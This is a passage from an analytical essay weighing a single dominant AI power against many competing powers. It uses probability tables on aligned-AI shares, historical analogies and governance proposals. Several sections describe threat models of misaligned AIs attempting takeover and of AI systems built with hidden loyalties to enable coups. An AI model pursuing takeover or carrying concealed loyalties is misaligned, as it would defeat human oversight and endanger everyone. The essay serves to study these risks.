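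Good values could disadvantage an agent in other ways. Carlsmith mentions refusing to lie or steal, protecting fragile human bodies, taking time to reflect, and making sure that one's successors keep the same goals. Each might slow a decent agent a little, and selection could amplify any of these disadvantages.

It is unclear how bad a world of locusts would be. Its inhabitants would have to build spaceships and outwit one another, and perhaps any mind capable of that is conscious. Carlsmith considers this an open question but still thinks that completely unrestrained competition could be terrible. An EA Forum commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated that ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation, but thought serious countermeasures would be necessary if attackers turned out to have the advantage in space.

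The obvious remedy is to prevent such agents from arising or growing strong. In the example with 3% and 2% growth, an annual tax of just under 1% of the faster population's resources would stop the selection, but someone would need the power to collect it. Carlsmith compares rulers who suppress potential rivals to the god Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one would overthrow him. Rules against dangerous competitors could end up blocking anything new. He still concludes that the best futures probably require some limits on competition.

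*The past and future of good and evil*, an essay on Robin Hanson's blog, is more skeptical of such limits. It traces the wish to govern competition to bands of foragers, where the danger came from coalitions inside the band, and says people use this wish to justify too much regulation. That history may explain why the argument for limits appeals to people, but it doesn't show whether locusts would win.

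### A 10% chance, taken once or many times

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that several powers are safer than one. They imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that it shares humanity's values. If one of them defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population survives, about a tenth of its members will be aligned.

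On average, however, aligned AIs hold 10% of the power in both cases. With a single winner, they have a one in ten chance of holding all of it, whereas in a large population they almost always hold a small share. The argument therefore works only if a small share is worth much more to humans than a small chance of having everything. It might be, because people could live very well on a tiny fraction of a superintelligent economy. But a small minority of aligned AIs might be unable to stop the majority from making the planet uninhabitable.

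The table shows the chance that humans survive if each of several equally powerful AIs has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, and a certain proportion of them must be aligned to protect humans.

| Aligned share that humans need | One AI | Ten AIs | A hundred AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5% | 10% | 65% | 98% |
| At least 10% | 10% | 65% | 55% |
| At least 20% | 10% | 26% | 0.2% |
| At least 30% | 10% | 7% | Almost 0% |

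If humans need only one AI in twenty to be friendly, a large population makes them much safer. If they need a fifth, ten AIs are better than one, but a hundred are far worse, because the aligned share will almost certainly be close to a tenth. Having more powers makes the outcome more predictable, which helps only when the predictable outcome is acceptable.

The assumption that each AI's 10% chance is independent is as doubtful as the same assumption about developers' errors. If there is a 50% chance that all ten AIs succeed or fail together, and they are otherwise independent, the 65% in the table falls to 38%. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* also describes how, when similar AI agents all make the same mistake, their agreement looks like confirmation. People may therefore believe they have ten independent guardians when they have ten copies of one.

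Aligned AIs must then have enough influence to help. Under the earlier contest formula, an aligned AI with a tenth of the total strength would beat the other nine united against it 10% of the time if m is 1, which is no better than the single gamble. If m is 3, it would win about one time in 700. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would reply that the other nine also disagree among themselves and might need the aligned one as an ally. They point out that small states often have influence as members of coalitions. But small states usually have something to offer, such as a port, a vote or a mineral, and an AI that spends part of its strength protecting humans might have less to offer than its rivals.

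An AI with bad goals may also hold back from a takeover that could fail, as the leader may in the earlier attack model. Carlsmith told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that spreading power more widely makes it much more complicated for an AI to decide whether to attempt a takeover. This caution is a second source of safety when there are many powers, and it works even if none of them is aligned.

The argument also requires serious conflict to be rare. A single winner takes its gamble once, but several powers face the danger of war every year. Suppose ten AIs give humanity a 65% chance of having a protector, and each year brings a 1% chance of a war that kills everyone. After about 190 years, humanity's chance of having survived falls to 10%, the same as with one AI. If the yearly chance of such a war is 0.1%, the same drop takes nearly 1,900 years, by which time the powers might have found a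 more lasting peace.

The 10% chance of alignment may also differ between the two worlds. An AI that cared about others might have refused to attack, so the chance that a conqueror is aligned could be below 10%. On the other hand, a single careful project that never had any rivals would have had more time for safety. To match the 65% in the table, it would have to raise its chance of alignment from 10% to 65%, or only to 26% if humans needed two of the ten AIs on their side.

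### Rulers without rivals

Even an AI that reliably does what it is told could be disastrous if the wrong people control it. Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, warn that AI surveillance might support "an unshakable totalitarian regime". Dictators have always depended on soldiers, officials and informers, who can refuse to obey. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed after elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament, an order that obedient AI systems would have carried out.

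Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A head of state or a company executive could replace officials loyal to the law with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that later run the army. Or a small group could keep the best models to itself and use them to plan a takeover that nobody else understood in time to stop it. Competition among developers makes the last method harder but helps less against the first, because an elected president might control the armed forces however many companies supply them.

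*Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that an organisation with ultimate power would attract ruthless people who want to lead it. It would also be a single target for thieves and blackmailers, and it might have fewer people testing its AI for deception than a whole industry would. The essay argues from history that unipolar government is associated with totalitarianism. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because no government has ever ruled the world. National dictatorships show what unchecked rulers do at home, but they all still had other countries to fear or copy.

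Independent neighbours have helped states see their mistakes. In 1948, the Soviet authorities banned genetics in favour of the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, and the subject did not recover there until the mid-1960s. Meanwhile, biologists abroad discovered the structure of DNA, so Soviet scientists could see what they had missed. If Lysenko's patrons had ruled the whole world, nobody would have had a working example of genetics research to compare with his theories.

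When there are several powers, one can learn from another's failure, so the world is better at correcting mistakes that leave survivors. However, it is worse at avoiding mistakes that kill everyone, because any of the powers might make them. Which effect matters more depends on how many of the dangers ahead could kill everyone, and people who worry about engineered pandemics or runaway AI tend to think several could.

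An essay in Palladium, an American magazine, argues that a lasting singleton is impossible. In its view, minds and governments hold together mainly because they face outside resistance, so a ruler with no enemies would split into factions. A superintelligence would need separate parts to run its data centres, factories and weapons, and each part would develop its own interests. Its values would also go out of date as it changed the world.

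Roman history offers some support for this. The historian Sallust blamed Rome's civil wars on the destruction of Carthage, the rival that had kept Romans united. But one-man rule followed those wars and lasted for centuries, so factional conflict need not bring back a world of many powers. The mathematical part of the argument is less convincing. The essay lists Löb's theorem among the results that suggest no mind can fully unify itself, yet the same theorem allows two FairBots to cooperate. If the essay is right, a single power is much less appealing but still dangerous, since a civil war among the parts of a superintelligence could be as deadly as a war between states.

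If the essay is wrong, creating a singleton would be a mistake that is very hard to undo. Separate powers could still merge if they came to regret their independence, but the subjects of a bad singleton could not simply choose to divide it. This is a reason to avoid creating one early, when people know least about what they would be locking in, though the reason is weaker if the yearly risk of catastrophe among several powers is high.

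### Arrangements in between

Most actual proposals fall between a world ruler and a free-for-all. Each of them reduces some dangers and increases others.

| Arrangement | Danger it reduces | Danger it raises |
|---|---|---|
| One joint AI project in a country or alliance | Racing among its own developers | A coup by the people who run it, and errors with no second opinion |
| Several projects with outside supervision | A coup, or one flaw in every system | Racing, and theft from the least secure project |
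| A coalition of democracies with a shared lead | War or domination among its members | Attack by outsiders who fear domination |
| Priority for defensive technology | Conquest, pandemics and cyberattacks | Aggression by a power that feels safe behind its defences |
| Many powers with shared rules on a few dangers | Catastrophes that any one power could cause | Secret cheating, and abuse by the enforcers |

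In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson tentatively favoured several projects because a single one would concentrate so much power. They found it unclear whether merging them would slow the race, because a merger would remove domestic rivals but might alarm China.

Adding projects also adds people who might attempt a coup, so having several projects isn't automatically safer. Suppose the leaders of any project have a 5% chance of attempting one, and that an attempt from a project with no rivals succeeds 80% of the time. A single project then carries a 4% risk of a successful coup. Five projects are safer only if the others can detect and resist an attempt well enough to cut its chance of success below about 16%. That may be realistic if the projects are equally advanced and report to different people. If one of them is a year ahead, the other four can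 do little to stop a coup by its leaders.

Supporters of a coalition of democracies hope to combine a decisive lead with some internal checks. As Amadori and colleagues describe, Amodei wrote of an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union fell. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States first make its victory obvious and then offer China a deal. China would accept limits on dangerous AI in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference. Neither man was sure the democracies would win.

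This promise is as hard to believe as the American promises that Patell and Guest discuss, and China would have the same reason to act first. Offering the deal earlier, while China could still refuse it, would make the promise easier to enforce but the terms less favourable to the coalition.

The internal checks also depend on which partners control key resources. At present, Taiwan and the Netherlands could slow an American government that turned on its partners, because Taiwan has its chip factories and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest chips. Once AI and robots could build chip factories anywhere, the partners would lose this leverage unless they had already secured another source of it, such as their own copies of the leading models. Amadori and colleagues also note that a state that won the race might not remain internally stable.

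Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a different approach in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He wants to speed up technologies that make defending easier than attacking, such as air filters and rapid vaccines against pandemics, and software that can be mathematically proven secure. If these worked well enough, many powers could coexist without a ruler to protect them. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which allows each part of a computer only the access it needs, so someone who breaks into one part does not get the rest. Vehicles and other autonomous systems that used seL4 withstood attacks in a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

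Some defensive technologies don't make the world safer. A vaccine protects people without helping them attack anyone, but a perfect missile shield would let its owner launch a nuclear war without fear of retaliation, which would alarm everyone else. Defence-first policy works best with technologies that all sides can share without weakening deterrence. But it does little about the slow loss that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, since filters and firewalls can't keep a government dependent on its citizens. Buterin later suggested, as a fallback, that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two if AI became too dangerous.

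A fallback like that requires the last arrangement, in which powers stay independent but accept common rules on a few subjects. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War, and almost every country has kept to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. Cooperation was unusually easy in both cases, because nobody wanted smallpox and industry soon had substitutes for the chemicals. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons is a closer comparison, because those weapons give their owners power. Most countries have obeyed it, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built a bomb.

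The world has so far survived having nine nuclear powers, but it might not survive nine powers armed with self-copying weapons or contagious diseases, so the rules on those dangers would have to work almost perfectly. Inspectors would need access to every large data centre and many laboratories, and a way to stop violators quickly. Whoever controlled this enforcement system would be close to ruling the world. Requiring several rival blocs to agree before anyone could use it would reduce the danger of abuse, but each bloc could then veto action against its own violations.
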